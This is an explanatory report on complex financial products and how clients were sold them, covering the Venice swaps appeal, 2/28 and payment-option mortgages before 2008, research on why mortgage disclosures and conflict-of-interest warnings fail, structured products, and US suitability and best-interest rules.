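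The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed this in December 2023. It held that the swaps were a hedge and did not involve forbidden borrowing, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Venice swaps decision sunk by Court of Appeal (Banca Intesa v Venezia)* (2024). Mondaq's *Court of Appeal overturns High Court's high profile Italian swaps decision* explains that building the cost of leaving the old swap into the new one did not make the new swap a gamble or a loan.

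There is a good case for this result. The new swaps matched the bond in size and length, which the German courts and the FSA also treated as the mark of a real hedge. The trial judge had found that the Cattolica ruling radically changed the accepted understanding of Italian law, and banks could hardly have followed it in 2007. If a town could escape any swap that lost money and keep those that made money, few banks would sell it a hedge. But the Court of Appeal refused to hear the banks' argument that the Cattolica ruling should not apply to older contracts, and Macfarlanes' *Local authority had capacity to enter swaps, but "jurisprudential jeopardy" remains* warned that the ruling's effect on other towns' swaps was still uncertain.

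The ruling settled whether Venice had the power to sign, but not whether the deal served Venetians. In 2007, the city had a loss of about €8 million on its old swap. Restructuring let it spread that cost over payments that residents would make until 2037, instead of paying it all at once.

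## What did borrowers sign when they took complex mortgages before 2008?

Before 2008, American households could put off part of what they owed, as Venice did, by taking mortgages whose early payments did not cover the interest. Others took loans that charged one rate for two years and a much higher one afterwards. Unlike the city, these households had no finance department, and they pledged their own homes. The person who explained the loan was often a broker who earned more if the borrower accepted a higher rate.

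### A low rate for two years

Lenders sold the two-year loans mainly to subprime borrowers, broadly people with poor credit records. The industry had no consistent definition of subprime, according to *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash. One method was to count every loan with an interest rate above a given level as subprime.

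The standard version, known as a 2/28, had a fixed rate for two years and a floating rate for the other 28. Every six months the lender reset the floating rate to a market rate plus a margin, for example six percentage points. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) gives the rates on loans of this kind made in January 2005, which were 7.5 per cent at first and 11.4 per cent from January 2007. On a loan of $200,000, that raises the monthly payment from about $1,398 to $1,945.

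The contract typically stopped the rate from falling below its opening level, so borrowers carried the risk of a rise but could gain little from a fall. When loans made in January 2007 reset two years later, market rates had fallen sharply, and the contract's formula gave a rate below the opening one, but borrowers kept paying the opening rate.

A borrower could still have a sensible reason to take such a loan. Foote and colleagues point out that 12 monthly payments in a row often qualified someone with bad credit for a cheaper mortgage, so many people meant to replace the loan before the higher rate cost them much. But a new lender would want the house to be worth more than the debt. Eric Thorson, the Treasury's inspector general, told a Senate subcommittee that the crisis began when house prices stopped rising and borrowers "could no longer refinance their way out of financial difficulty"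 (*Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*, 2010).

### A payment smaller than the interest

The payment-option loan, or option ARM (adjustable-rate mortgage), let the borrower choose each month how much to pay. It often charged 1 per cent interest for the first month only, according to the ABA Journal's *Option ARM Killed Bank & Homeowners*. The lender then charged a full market rate, but the minimum payment did not cover the interest.

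Take a loan of $400,000 at 7 per cent. The lender sets the minimum payment as if the rate were 1 per cent for all 30 years:

$$400{,}000 \times \frac{0.01/12}{1-(1+0.01/12)^{-360}} \approx 1{,}287$$

One month's interest at 7 per cent is $2,333. A family that pays the minimum is $1,047 short, and the lender adds the shortfall to the debt, a process called negative amortization. The next month's interest is slightly higher because the family now owes more. The debt keeps growing until the lender recalculates the payment so that it will pay off the loan in the time left. In this example, that happens after five years. The example leaves out the single month at 1 per cent and the small yearly increases in the minimum that contracts usually allowed.

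| | Payment-option loan, minimum paid | Ordinary fixed-rate loan |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment, first five years | $1,287 | $2,661 |
| Debt after two years | $426,900 | $391,600 |
| Debt after five years | $474,900 | $376,500 |
| Monthly payment from year six | $3,357 | $2,661 |

The payment rises to 2.6 times its earlier amount even though interest rates have not changed. A contract could also bring this increase forward once the debt reached a ceiling. If the ceiling were 110 per cent of the original loan, this family would reach it in just under three years. If the house cost $450,000, its price would have to rise by more than 5 per cent in five years to match the debt.

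Over five years the family pays $82,500 less than it would on the ordinary loan and owes $98,400 more. The difference is interest at 7 per cent on the money it kept, so the arithmetic doesn't make the loan a swindle. The loan might be useful to someone with an uneven income, such as a builder or a salesman on commission. Foote and colleagues add that the product was old. Regulators approved it for general use in 1981, and by 1996 it made up a third of new mortgages in California.

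However, few borrowers seem to have used the payment option for flexibility. An August 2006 internal presentation at Washington Mutual (WaMu), a large savings bank in Seattle, indicated that over 95% of its payment-option borrowers were making the minimum payment, treating an amount such as $1,287 as the regular payment on the loan.

### What the papers showed

At the closing, the meeting at which the loan took effect, the borrower signed a promissory note, which contained the rate formula, and a document pledging the house. Lenders usually asked for a signature on the disclosures too, as proof of delivery. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 required lenders to give borrowers a written statement of what the credit would cost, including a payment schedule and the annual percentage rate, which combines interest and certain fees. A 1974 law added an estimate of the closing charges soon after the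 application and a full settlement statement at the closing. Applicants for adjustable loans also received a government booklet and a description of how that type of loan worked.

The papers contained the terms, including the reset and the possibility that the debt would grow, but it was hard to find in them how those terms would affect a particular household. The loan description could base its example on a $10,000 loan, so a family borrowing $400,000 had to multiply the figures by 40. Lenders calculated the payment schedule as if market rates would stay where they were on the day of signing. In January 2005 the usual benchmark was just under 3 per cent, so with a margin of six points the schedule for a 2/28 would have shown a rate of about 9 per cent after the first two years. On a $200,000 loan, that meant a monthly payment of about $1,600. Two years later the typical rate was 11.4 per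 cent, which raised the payment to $1,945.

One edition of the *Consumer Handbook on Adjustable-Rate Mortgages* told borrowers to find out the most their minimum payment could be after one, three and five years, and left blanks for the answers. Borrowers who filled these in correctly would have seen the danger, but that depended on their own persistence and on the honesty of a lender or broker who wanted to close the loan.

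The broker's pay was even harder to discover. Woodward and Hall (2012) explain in *Diagnosing Consumer Confusion and Sub-Optimal Shopping Effort* that the early estimate did not have to show what the lender would pay the broker. It did not have to add up the broker's own fees either. The lender's payment appeared only on the settlement statement, long after borrowers had chosen the loan, among many other entries and under a name few borrowers would recognise.

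### What borrowers knew about their loans

*Do Homeowners Know Their House Values and Mortgage Terms?* (Bucks and Pence, 2006) compared what American households said about their mortgages in a 2001 survey with what lenders reported. Borrowers' answers on basic terms, such as the length of the loan, the size of the payment and whether the rate was fixed, closely matched the lenders' data.

People with adjustable loans knew much less about how far their rate could move. Among them, 35% did not know the limit on each rate change, 41% did not know their highest possible rate, and 28% did not know which market rate their loan followed. Those who did answer tended to underestimate how much their rate could change. In *Why Don't ARM Borrowers Understand their Interest Rates?*, Pence reports that 40% of borrowers said each change was limited to one percentage point or less, while the true share in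 lenders' data was 1.5%.

Borrowers with little financial room for a mistake were the most likely not to know their loan terms. In households with incomes under $50,000, 40% did not know the limit on each rate change, against 13% of those with incomes above $150,000. A later version of the study, *Do borrowers know their mortgage terms?* (Bucks and Pence, 2008), found that borrowers whose payments could change most if rates rose were more likely not to know their terms. Borrowers who looked at their loan documents during the interview did not do detectably better than the rest.

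These figures should be read with caution because the survey covered only 238 households with adjustable loans, and some may have understood the terms when they signed and then forgotten them. Not knowing the terms also matters little to someone who expects to move in two years or whose payment is small. Bucks and Pence simulated a rise in interest rates of four percentage points over two years and estimated that about one borrower in ten would be surprised by a payment increase worth more than 5 per cent of income. But in 2001, when the survey took place, payment-option loans and loans like the 2/28 were rare among the households it covered. Borrowers who misjudged a simple cap were unlikely to find these later products easier to understand.

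### What the broker earned

The best evidence on brokers' pay comes from plain loans. Woodward and Hall studied 1,525 brokered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages from six weeks of 2001. The Federal Housing Administration, a government insurer, bore essentially all the default risk, so neither the broker nor the lender had much reason to charge a risky borrower more.

The lender paid the broker a commission, called a yield-spread premium, that rose with the borrower's interest rate. On one lender's price list from April 2000, the commission for a loan with 60 days to close was 0.25 per cent of the sum borrowed at an interest rate of 8.25 per cent, and 2.25 per cent at 8.875 per cent. On a $100,000 loan, a broker who persuaded a customer to accept the higher rate earned another $2,000, and the customer paid $44 more a month.

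The commission a lender paid the broker could help a borrower who was short of cash, because it could replace her fees at closing. Woodward and Hall give the example of a broker whose costs are $2,400 and who gets $2,300 from the lender. A well-informed borrower would pay him the remaining $100, but the borrower in the example pays $1,800, spread over items such as a "document review fee" and a "funding fee". In their data, borrowers who paid substantial sums both in cash and through the commission paid about twice as much in total as similar borrowers who paid no cash. African American and Latino borrowers paid hundreds of dollars more than otherwise similar white borrowers.

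Woodward and Hall think most borrowers compared no more than two brokers, and estimate that the typical borrower of $100,000 would have saved about $981 by getting one more quote. They concede that some people may dislike haggling so much that they knowingly give up the money. Confusion seems the more likely explanation, and earlier notice of the commission might not have prevented it. In an experiment by the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, such a notice misled many people into choosing the more expensive loan.

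If brokers could overcharge on the simplest mortgages, they had more scope to do so on complicated ones, and lenders gave them a reason to sell those. The ABA Journal reported that brokers earned especially high commissions on payment-option loans. In 2003 WaMu studied how to sell more of these loans, calling them "our most profitable mortgage loan". According to HousingWire's summary of the inquiry commission's findings, many of the bank's brokers thought the loans were bad for customers. One participant in the bank's research said, "You're going to have to change the mindset."

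Some of the strongest evidence of mis-selling in this episode is that people who met the customers doubted the loan suited them, and the bank treated their doubt as an obstacle to sales.

### What the lenders knew

Senior managers had warnings too. In September 2004, Angelo Mozilo, who ran Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, wrote to his executives of "a clear deterioration in the credit quality of loans being originated" at his own company and at others. National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report* quotes the letter. Vanasek, a former WaMu risk officer, told senators that he had "constantly" warned the bank's top executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former WaMu risk officers say warnings were ignored*.

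The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that WaMu and its subprime lender, Long Beach, steered borrowers to riskier loans, used low opening rates to entice them into larger loans, and accepted applications without checking the borrower's income.

But Mozilo's letter shows only that he knew the loans were getting riskier. The strongest defence of the industry starts with the fact that a lender can know this and still expect to be repaid, if he thinks the house will rise in value enough to cover the debt whatever happens to the borrower.

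### Did the loans cause the defaults?

Foote and colleagues argue that rising payments did not cause the defaults, contrary to the popular account in which brokers sold people loans that looked affordable and the borrowers lost their homes when the rate jumped. If rising payments had been the cause, defaults should have jumped two years after the loans began, when the fixed rate on a 2/28 mortgage ended. Borrowers who took a 2/28 in January 2005 had the largest payment increase, but their defaults did not jump when it came. Loans made in January 2006 had a much smaller increase and performed worse, and those made in January 2007 had no increase and performed worst.

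Among borrowers who stopped paying and lost their homes to foreclosure from 2007 to 2010, only 12% had a higher payment when they first defaulted than when they took out the loan, and 84% had the same payment. Fixed-rate loans accounted for 59% of the foreclosures. Among subprime loans made between 2005 and 2007, 53% of adjustable-rate loans and 48% of fixed-rate loans were at least 90 days overdue at some point.

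Falling house prices fit the evidence better. A homeowner who loses her job can sell and repay the loan if the house is worth more than the debt, but otherwise she often cannot, and foreclosure may be the only outcome. Later buyers had less time to gain from rising prices before the fall, which would explain why the 2007 loans did worst even though their payments had not increased. Before prices fell, the same kinds of loan had mostly worked. More than 80% of borrowers with low credit scores who took loans before 2006 had either repaid or avoided serious arrears two years later.

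Foote and colleagues also argue that the industry believed as firmly as its customers that house prices would rise. In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated that a pool of subprime loans would lose 17.1 per cent if house prices fell by 5 per cent a year, but they gave such a fall a probability of only 5 per cent. Losses on similar loans later came to about 22 per cent, close to the estimate. Many of the firms with the largest losses had made subprime loans themselves, and executives of Bear Stearns, the investment bank most closely associated with the market, had put their own money into its failing mortgage funds. Some of the biggest winners were outsiders with no mortgage experience who bet that prices would fall.

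In their view, better forms would have changed little. Most borrowers who defaulted were paying what they had agreed to pay from the start, and people who expect house prices to keep rising will not worry about a higher payment in two years.

The comparison of loan batches convincingly refutes the claim that resets started the crisis. The 12% figure is less conclusive about the harm that complex loans did, although Foote and colleagues call it an upper limit on the foreclosures that fixed-rate loans would have prevented. It measures payments, and a payment-option loan can harm a borrower without raising the payment. If the family with the $400,000 loan had defaulted after two years, it would still have been paying the original minimum and so would have counted among the 84%. By then the loan would have added nearly $27,000 to the family's debt, and whether the family can sell depends on the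 size of that debt relative to the value of the house.

The limit also assumes that borrowers would have taken fixed-rate loans of the same size. A family that could afford $1,287 a month could have afforded a fixed-rate loan of only about $193,000, so it would have bought a cheaper house or none. This doesn't make the popular account correct, because many people with fixed-rate loans also defaulted, but the 12% may understate the damage done by low opening payments.

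### What is left of the charge

Even if Foote and colleagues are right about the defaults, the fall in house prices doesn't excuse anyone who overcharged a customer or talked her into an unsuitable loan. The overpayments Woodward and Hall measured occurred in 2001, on loans to fairly creditworthy people, and would have been just as large if prices had kept rising.

The shared mistake about house prices is a better excuse for the banks and investors who put up the money and lost it than for the brokers. Brokers put up no money and lost nothing if the borrower defaulted, so they had the same reason to sell an expensive loan whatever they believed about prices. Foote and colleagues reply that the lender decides whether to make a loan, which is true, but the broker chose which loans the customer saw.

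A seller who sincerely expects house prices to rise can still explain what happens if they fall, just as a swap seller can explain break costs. Lehman's analysts had worked this out for investors in 2005. Similar reasoning shows that a borrower whose house loses a fifth of its value and who also loses their job will probably lose the house. Foote and colleagues themselves say that borrowers most need to know that the house may soon be worth much less than the mortgage, and that none of the new forms regulators had proposed by 2012 included this. They doubt that disclosure can stop a bubble, but a household that took the warning seriously might have kept more savings.

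Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on their paper, responds with a different argument. It argues that households could not form a sound view of future house prices, yet the system let them bet many times their wealth on those prices. Professionals made the same bet and lost, but on this view that does not excuse the regulators who allowed it. This is an argument for placing a duty on the expert, because a borrower who cannot judge the main risk gains little from a full description of the minor ones.

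Legal claims of mis-selling were often weaker than the facts suggest. Federal law put no general duty on American lenders to check that a borrower could repay until Congress added one in 2010. Before then, a broker who sold a payment-option loan to a retired couple on a fixed income might have broken no federal rule if the paperwork was in order.

The dispute over causes matters most when calculating how much a wronged borrower lost. Under the test that the British swap reviewers used, a family that would have bought the same house with a fixed-rate loan would recover its excess interest and fees, perhaps a few thousand dollars. It would recover nothing for the home, which it would probably have lost anyway. A family that would have borrowed $193,000, or gone on renting, could claim far more. Loan records don't show which of these a borrower would have done, because they cover only what people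 signed.

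## Why do disclosures fail to inform the people who sign them?

A signature on a mortgage form does not show how much of it the borrower understood. Researchers have studied this by giving people the forms and asking what the loan would cost. They have also paid people to act on advice after warning them that the adviser gained from misleading them.

A disclosure can fail in five ways. The client may not read it, or may read it without understanding it. The salesperson may contradict it. The disclosure may leave out the fact that would have changed the client's mind, or it may arrive when refusing has become expensive. Each failure needs its own remedy. Clearer wording, for example, helps only clients who read the form.

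### Trusting instead of reading

In 2004 and 2005 the FTC interviewed 36 people in a Maryland suburb of Washington who had taken out a mortgage within the previous four months. *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007) reports that some of them had relied on the loan officer or broker to explain the loan, or on the lender's reputation or a friend's recommendation, instead of checking the terms themselves.

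The borrowers brought their loan papers, so the interviewers could compare what people believed with what they had signed. Many had loans that cost considerably more than they thought, or that carried an early repayment penalty they didn't know about. The group was too small to show how common this is, but some of the confused borrowers had spent a good deal of time comparing offers, which suggests that diligence is not enough.

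### Testing the forms

In late 2005 the FTC ran a larger test to find out what people understand when they do read. It gave 819 recent mortgage customers in 12 places the papers for two invented fixed-rate loans, and asked them to find particular costs and say which loan was cheaper. Half used the existing federal forms, and half used a three-page form that Lacko and Pappalardo had designed from scratch, with the main costs summarised on the first page. Some of the loans were simple, while others had interest-only payments, optional insurance, a penalty for early repayment and a balloon payment (a large sum due at the end).

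People with the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, against 80% for people with the new form. These are the shares who got some of the main points wrong:

| What people had to find | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with new form |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Whether the loan included optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Whether refinancing within two years brought a penalty | 68% | 44% |
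| Amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| Interest rate | 32% | 20% |
| Balloon payment | 30% | 30% |

Borrowers with good credit scored 62.0% on the existing forms, barely higher than subprime borrowers, who scored 59.6%. The new form raised scores by 22 percentage points for complicated loans and 16 for simple ones. But three in ten people still missed the balloon payment, even though the new form highlighted it.

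Congress later told a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), to merge the federal forms. The agency refined its design over ten rounds of small-scale testing, and its contractor, Kleimann Communication Group, then compared the result with the old forms. Kleimann's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) describes sessions with 858 people in 20 places. About half of the participants had bought or refinanced a home in the previous five years. The test covered both fixed and adjustable loans, and the harder examples included loans on which the debt could grow.

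People answered 59.3% of the questions correctly with the old forms and 76.2% with the new ones. The gain was about the same for easy and hard loans, and for experienced and inexperienced people. With the old forms, people did worst on the final papers borrowers receive for the closing, answering only 42.1% of those questions correctly. The CFPB's own staff wrote the questions and the answer key, which is a reason for slight caution, but the result is very close to the FTC's.

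The two tests are good evidence that disclosure can improve, and that badly designed forms caused much of the confusion before 2008. They are weaker evidence of what happens in a lender's office, because the people tested had the forms in front of them, time to study them and nobody urging them to sign. Real borrowers have more money at stake and might concentrate harder, but many of those the FTC interviewed had not. Neither test measured whether people with better forms chose better loans.

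### When the salesperson contradicts the paper

Lacko and Pappalardo (2008) pointed out in *Improving Mortgage Disclosures* that the FTC's cases against deceptive lenders had already shown that the required forms did not prevent deception. The agency's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, welcomed the new form but said that disclosures alone would not stop deceptive lending, HousingWire reported. The salesperson usually speaks before the client reads anything, and the client interprets the disclosure in light of what he has heard. Mr Bailey, who thought his swap was a kind of insurance, could have read the word "swap" many times without changing his mind.

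One common response to conflicts of interest is to make advisers reveal what they stand to gain. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, found that virtually every policy meant to deal with such conflicts included disclosure. Clients who know that an adviser is biased are supposed to discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this and found that the warning could leave clients worse off.

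Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results in detail. In the first experiment, 147 students valued jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down their own figure. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. The researchers disclosed this conflict to some estimators, in bold type under the suggestion, but not to others.

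In an experiment where people used advisers' suggestions to estimate how much money was in jars, the jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested $16.48 on average, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but their estimates were off by an average of $6.69, compared with $5.14 for those who did not know about it. They also earned less per round ($1.25 compared with $1.59), but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

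Cain acknowledged a weakness in this experiment. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the true value. The warned estimators' average guess was $18.14, almost exactly right, but they lost money because their individual guesses were scattered widely above and below the true value.

The second experiment avoided this problem by using four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000, prices the 261 participants could judge fairly well. Each estimator saw a photograph and details of each house and kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers also saw tax valuations and the prices of similar homes. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote out the warning by hand.

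Conflicted advisers privately valued the houses at about $203,500 on average. They suggested $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Disclosure raised the advice by about $19,000, but the estimators they advised increased their discount by only about $14,000. These estimators earned $1.37 a house without disclosure and $0.87 with it, a statistically significant difference. Estimators whose advisers had no conflict earned $1.86.

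Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the client to discount his figure may raise it to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that examined both mechanisms. The client cannot know how much to discount the figure. In another study in Cain's thesis, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Telling them that someone had chosen the figure to mislead them made no detectable difference to its influence.

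These were small experiments with small payments, and the advisers were anonymous and could not be sued. Later researchers have disagreed about how far the result extends. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the harm in other experiments, but argue that experiments with good results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

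Few people buy swaps or houses often enough to learn how much to distrust an adviser, so the finding that clients discount the advice too little probably applies to real sales. It is less certain that disclosure makes real advisers more biased, because bankers could lose their licences and reputations for biased advice.

### What the paper leaves out

In 2005 the two main federal mortgage forms did not have to state the interest rate, the full amount of the loan or the total settlement charges. The FTC tested a fuller version of one form, which many lenders used, so the legal minimum would have confused borrowers more than the FTC's results show. The required forms could also say that a borrower "may" face a penalty for early repayment, even though the lender knew whether the loan had one.

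These gaps are easy to fill. It is harder to help a buyer who has an accurate and complete contract but cannot tell what it is worth. The garden centre had this problem with its swap, and it is common with retail structured products, which are investments whose return follows a formula based on something like a share index. In 2009 Commerzbank sold one called 6.2% Reverse Exchangeable Total. It paid 6.2 per cent a year, but if the share index ended more than 30 per cent below its starting level, the buyer bore the whole fall. The buyer could read both terms and still not know whether 6.2 per cent was enough to compensate for the risk.

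Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, studied 53,541 such products that banks sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. They measured complexity mainly by counting the separate features in each payoff formula, and compared it with the headline rate, the yearly return in the best case. The headline rate averaged 8.2 per cent, while the five-year market rate averaged 3.7 per cent. When market rates fell by one point, the gap between the headline and market rates widened by about 0.64 points, and the products became riskier and more complex. The published version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Célérier and Vallée, 2017), describes the headline rate as "nested in a complex payoff formula".

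The 2016 paper also estimates what 141 of the products were worth on the day of sale. Banks charged an average hidden markup of 0.76% a year, or about €380 on €10,000 invested for five years, on top of the fees they disclosed. For each extra feature in the formula, the markup was 0.34 percentage points a year higher and the return at maturity was lower. European rules required sellers to disclose their fees from 2007, and Célérier and Vallée suggest that this may have encouraged banks to move their profit into the formula, where they did not have to disclose it.

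They read this as evidence that banks use complexity to attract people who want a high return, partly because savings banks, which serve mainly rural and low- to middle-income households, sold more complex products than commercial banks did. However, the same table shows that private banks, whose customers are wealthy, also sold products with more features than commercial banks did. Complexity may have appealed to rich buyers too, whether or not it served them better. The markup estimates cover products tied to a single index in two months, and depend on a pricing model.

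Vokata (2022) argues that a high price and a complicated formula do not prove exploitation, because investors differ and researchers cannot observe what they value. She therefore examined products whose design almost certainly did not benefit buyers, which combine a high-interest bond with an obligation to absorb losses when shares fall. The banks' motives are uncertain, but whatever they were, buyers who compared headline rates were comparing the wrong thing, and reading the full formula would not have shown them this.

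### When refusing is expensive

Many of the people the FTC interviewed found out about important costs only at the closing or afterwards, and some apparently learned of them during the interview. By the closing, a buyer has usually arranged to move and promised to pay the seller. Even an excellent form is little use then, because acting on it would mean giving up the house. Crestsign's director received the bank's risk paper only a week before his old lender's offer to waive a penalty expired.

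The CFPB tried to deal with this when it replaced the forms. According to its factsheet *Know Before You Owe* (2013), borrowers must receive the new forms before they make key decisions, and lenders cannot add or raise fees after the first estimate without a legitimate reason. The fee rule helps even borrowers who do not read the final papers, since it limits what those papers can contain.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

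The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, that mandatory disclosure is one of the most common forms of regulation and one of the least successful. For it to work, lawmakers must choose the right facts, sellers must present them properly, and ordinary people must read, understand and use them. A failure at any stage can defeat the scheme, and they think such failures are normal.

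Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not expect better drafting to solve the problem. A complex product is hard to describe simply without leaving out something important. Even if every form were short, people would still receive far too many of them, for phones, medical treatment, insurance and much else. Many people also dislike making technical decisions and would rather have advice than data. In their view, lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people. They consider mandatory disclosure harmful as well as useless, because it can take the place of better rules and give sellers a legal defence. The English swap cases support the point about legal defences, since banks used their risk documents to defeat claims over bad advice.

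The mortgage tests are the strongest evidence against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that simplification cannot work. The redesigned form helped most with the complicated loans, where it should have helped least if complex products could not be described clearly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly reply that the testers supplied the attention that real borrowers lack, and that a borrower who gets 80% of the answers right may still overlook the balloon payment.

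Their argument also concentrates on the person who signs, but journalists, rival sellers and regulators can use a disclosure even if no customer does. Célérier and Vallée could measure hidden markups because a commercial database had collected the payoff formulas of tens of thousands of products, partly from information that national regulators required banks to publish. A written statement can also help the client later. Mr Johnson had not read the documents for his car loan, but their false statement about a panel of lenders helped him win in the UK Supreme Court.

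Whether stricter rules should replace disclosure depends on how well those rules work, and they have drawbacks too. Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem largely right that a form will not protect an inexperienced client in a one-off purchase of a complicated product. They are less convincing about standard products that people can compare, where there is solid evidence that disclosure helps.

### When disclosure works

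People make better use of disclosures that contain few facts. The FTC's form got its results partly by leaving out figures that confused people, such as the "amount financed", which is less than the loan. But someone has to decide which facts matter, and the seller is badly placed to do so. A swap client would probably have learned more from one worked example of the break cost than from several pages of general warnings.

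Clients also need to be able to compare offers. In the CFPB's test, the new form raised scores by 24.1 points when people compared two loans, but by only 10.5 when they studied one. Woodward and Hall estimate that one more quote would have saved a typical borrower nearly $1,000. Structured products are hard to compare because banks design each one separately and usually offer it for only four to eight weeks.

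Clients need a specialist's help when the important fact is a price that only a specialist can estimate. Cain expects disclosure to help experienced repeat players, such as institutional investors and lawyers, who know how much to discount biased advice. An independent adviser whose pay does not depend on the sale can give a small client that skill. Some of the FTC's borrowers relied on a broker, but the broker often earned more when they paid more.

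The client also needs time to act on what he learns and a realistic way to refuse. The CFPB noted that refinancing borrowers can delay a closing more easily than home buyers can. A family that must leave its old house on Friday may sign on Thursday even if it has understood every page.

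## What do suitability and best-interest rules require of the expert?

Even a good disclosure may not enable a client to judge whether a product suits him, so some rules make the seller responsible for part of that judgement. The seller's share depends on the country, the product, the type of client and, above all, whether the seller recommended the product.

Another hypothetical client is a small property company that owns four shops and owes its bank 3 million pounds, euros or dollars on a floating-rate loan with five years left. Its two directors want protection against rising rates, and the bank would like to sell them a ten-year swap on the full amount. The swap would outlast the loan by five years, the same kind of mismatch that hurt Crestsign. A conscientious banker would not propose it unless the directors had firm plans to renew the loan, and the law in some jurisdictions would forbid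 proposing it without such plans.

### From disclosure to outright bans

The table sets out the main duties, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Duty | Who bears it | What triggers it | Can the client sign it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The seller | Almost any sale | Rarely, but a signature often serves as proof that the seller met it |
| Appropriateness test | The seller, in the EU and UK | A non-advised sale of a complex product | No, but the client can go ahead after a warning |
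| Suitability | The adviser or broker | A recommendation | Usually not, though some large clients can give up part of it |
| Best interest | Chiefly US brokers who advise individuals | A recommendation | No |
| Fiduciary duty | Investment advisers, trustees and others in a position of trust | The relationship itself | Not as a whole, but the client can consent to a particular conflict |
| Product design | The firms that create and distribute the product | Bringing it to market | No |
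| Outright ban | Every seller within its scope | The type of product or client | No, unless the client qualifies for a different class |

The product design duty is harder to avoid than fiduciary duty, though it requires less loyalty to the client. A firm must decide which clients a product is meant for before anyone sells it, so nothing a client later signs can affect the duty. Bans also apply no matter how well a salesman explains the product, as with the British banks' agreement to stop marketing structured collars to retail clients.

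A signature usually affects the stronger duties by preventing them from arising, and rarely by cancelling them. The client signs a statement that the seller gave no recommendation, or asks the seller to treat him as a professional.

### Brokers' recommendations in the United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, sets out its suitability rule in *2111. Suitability*. The reasonable-basis part requires a broker to study a product well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends a product without understanding it breaks the rule even if the product suits the customer. The customer-specific part requires the product to suit the particular customer, given their age, finances, goals, experience, need for ready cash and tolerance of risk.

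The quantitative part deals with trades that are reasonable individually but excessive together. FINRA's tests include the cost-equity ratio, the return an account must earn to cover its costs. If a customer with $100,000 pays $12,000 a year in commissions and charges, her investments have to earn 12 per cent a year before she gains anything.

Brokers cannot disclaim these responsibilities, so a clause like the one that defeated Crestsign would not help a broker who had made a recommendation. However, an institutional customer (broadly a bank, an insurer, a fund or anyone with at least $50 million in assets) can waive the customer-specific part of these responsibilities by confirming that it is exercising independent judgement, either trade by trade or for its whole account. The broker must also have reason to believe that the customer can evaluate the risks. The British swap review, by contrast,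 excluded most of its larger customers on size alone.

Since June 2020, a stricter rule has replaced FINRA's when brokers advise individuals. The text of the SEC's Regulation Best Interest appears in the eCFR's *§ 240.15l-1 Regulation best interest*, part of the US government's online code of regulations. A broker must act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation, without putting its own interest first, and it meets this standard by satisfying four obligations:

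- **Disclosure.** The broker states in writing, no later than the recommendation, its role, its fees, any limits on what it can recommend, and its conflicts of interest.
- **Care.** The broker must meet much the same tests as FINRA's, but must also weigh the cost of the product and must not put its own interest ahead of the customer's.
- **Conflict of interest.** The firm must disclose or eliminate its conflicts and reduce those that tempt individual salespeople to favour themselves. It must end sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to particular securities over a limited period.
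- **Compliance.** The firm must keep and enforce written procedures for meeting the whole rule.

The SEC's best-interest standard is weaker than it might have been. According to *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, the SEC left out a phrase from the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act that would have required advice "without regard to" the broker's own interest. Under the wording the SEC chose, a broker may earn more from one product than from another, provided the extra pay does not decide the recommendation. An outsider can seldom tell whether it did. The ban on short-term sales contests is easier to enforce because a regulator can check a bonus scheme without having to determine a broker's motives.

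Neither rule would apply to the property company's swap. An ordinary interest-rate swap is not a security, and Regulation Best Interest protects only individuals who use a recommendation for personal, family or household purposes. FINRA's rule would apply if the directors invested the company's spare cash in a structured note, but they would have to rely on the CFTC's rules for the swap that hedges its main debt.

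### American swap dealers, companies and towns

US law bars the smallest clients from private swaps. A company generally needs assets of more than $10 million, or a net worth of more than $1 million if it is hedging a business risk. The property company could buy the swap if its net worth were $1.2 million, but generally not if it were $900,000, however well the directors understood the contract.

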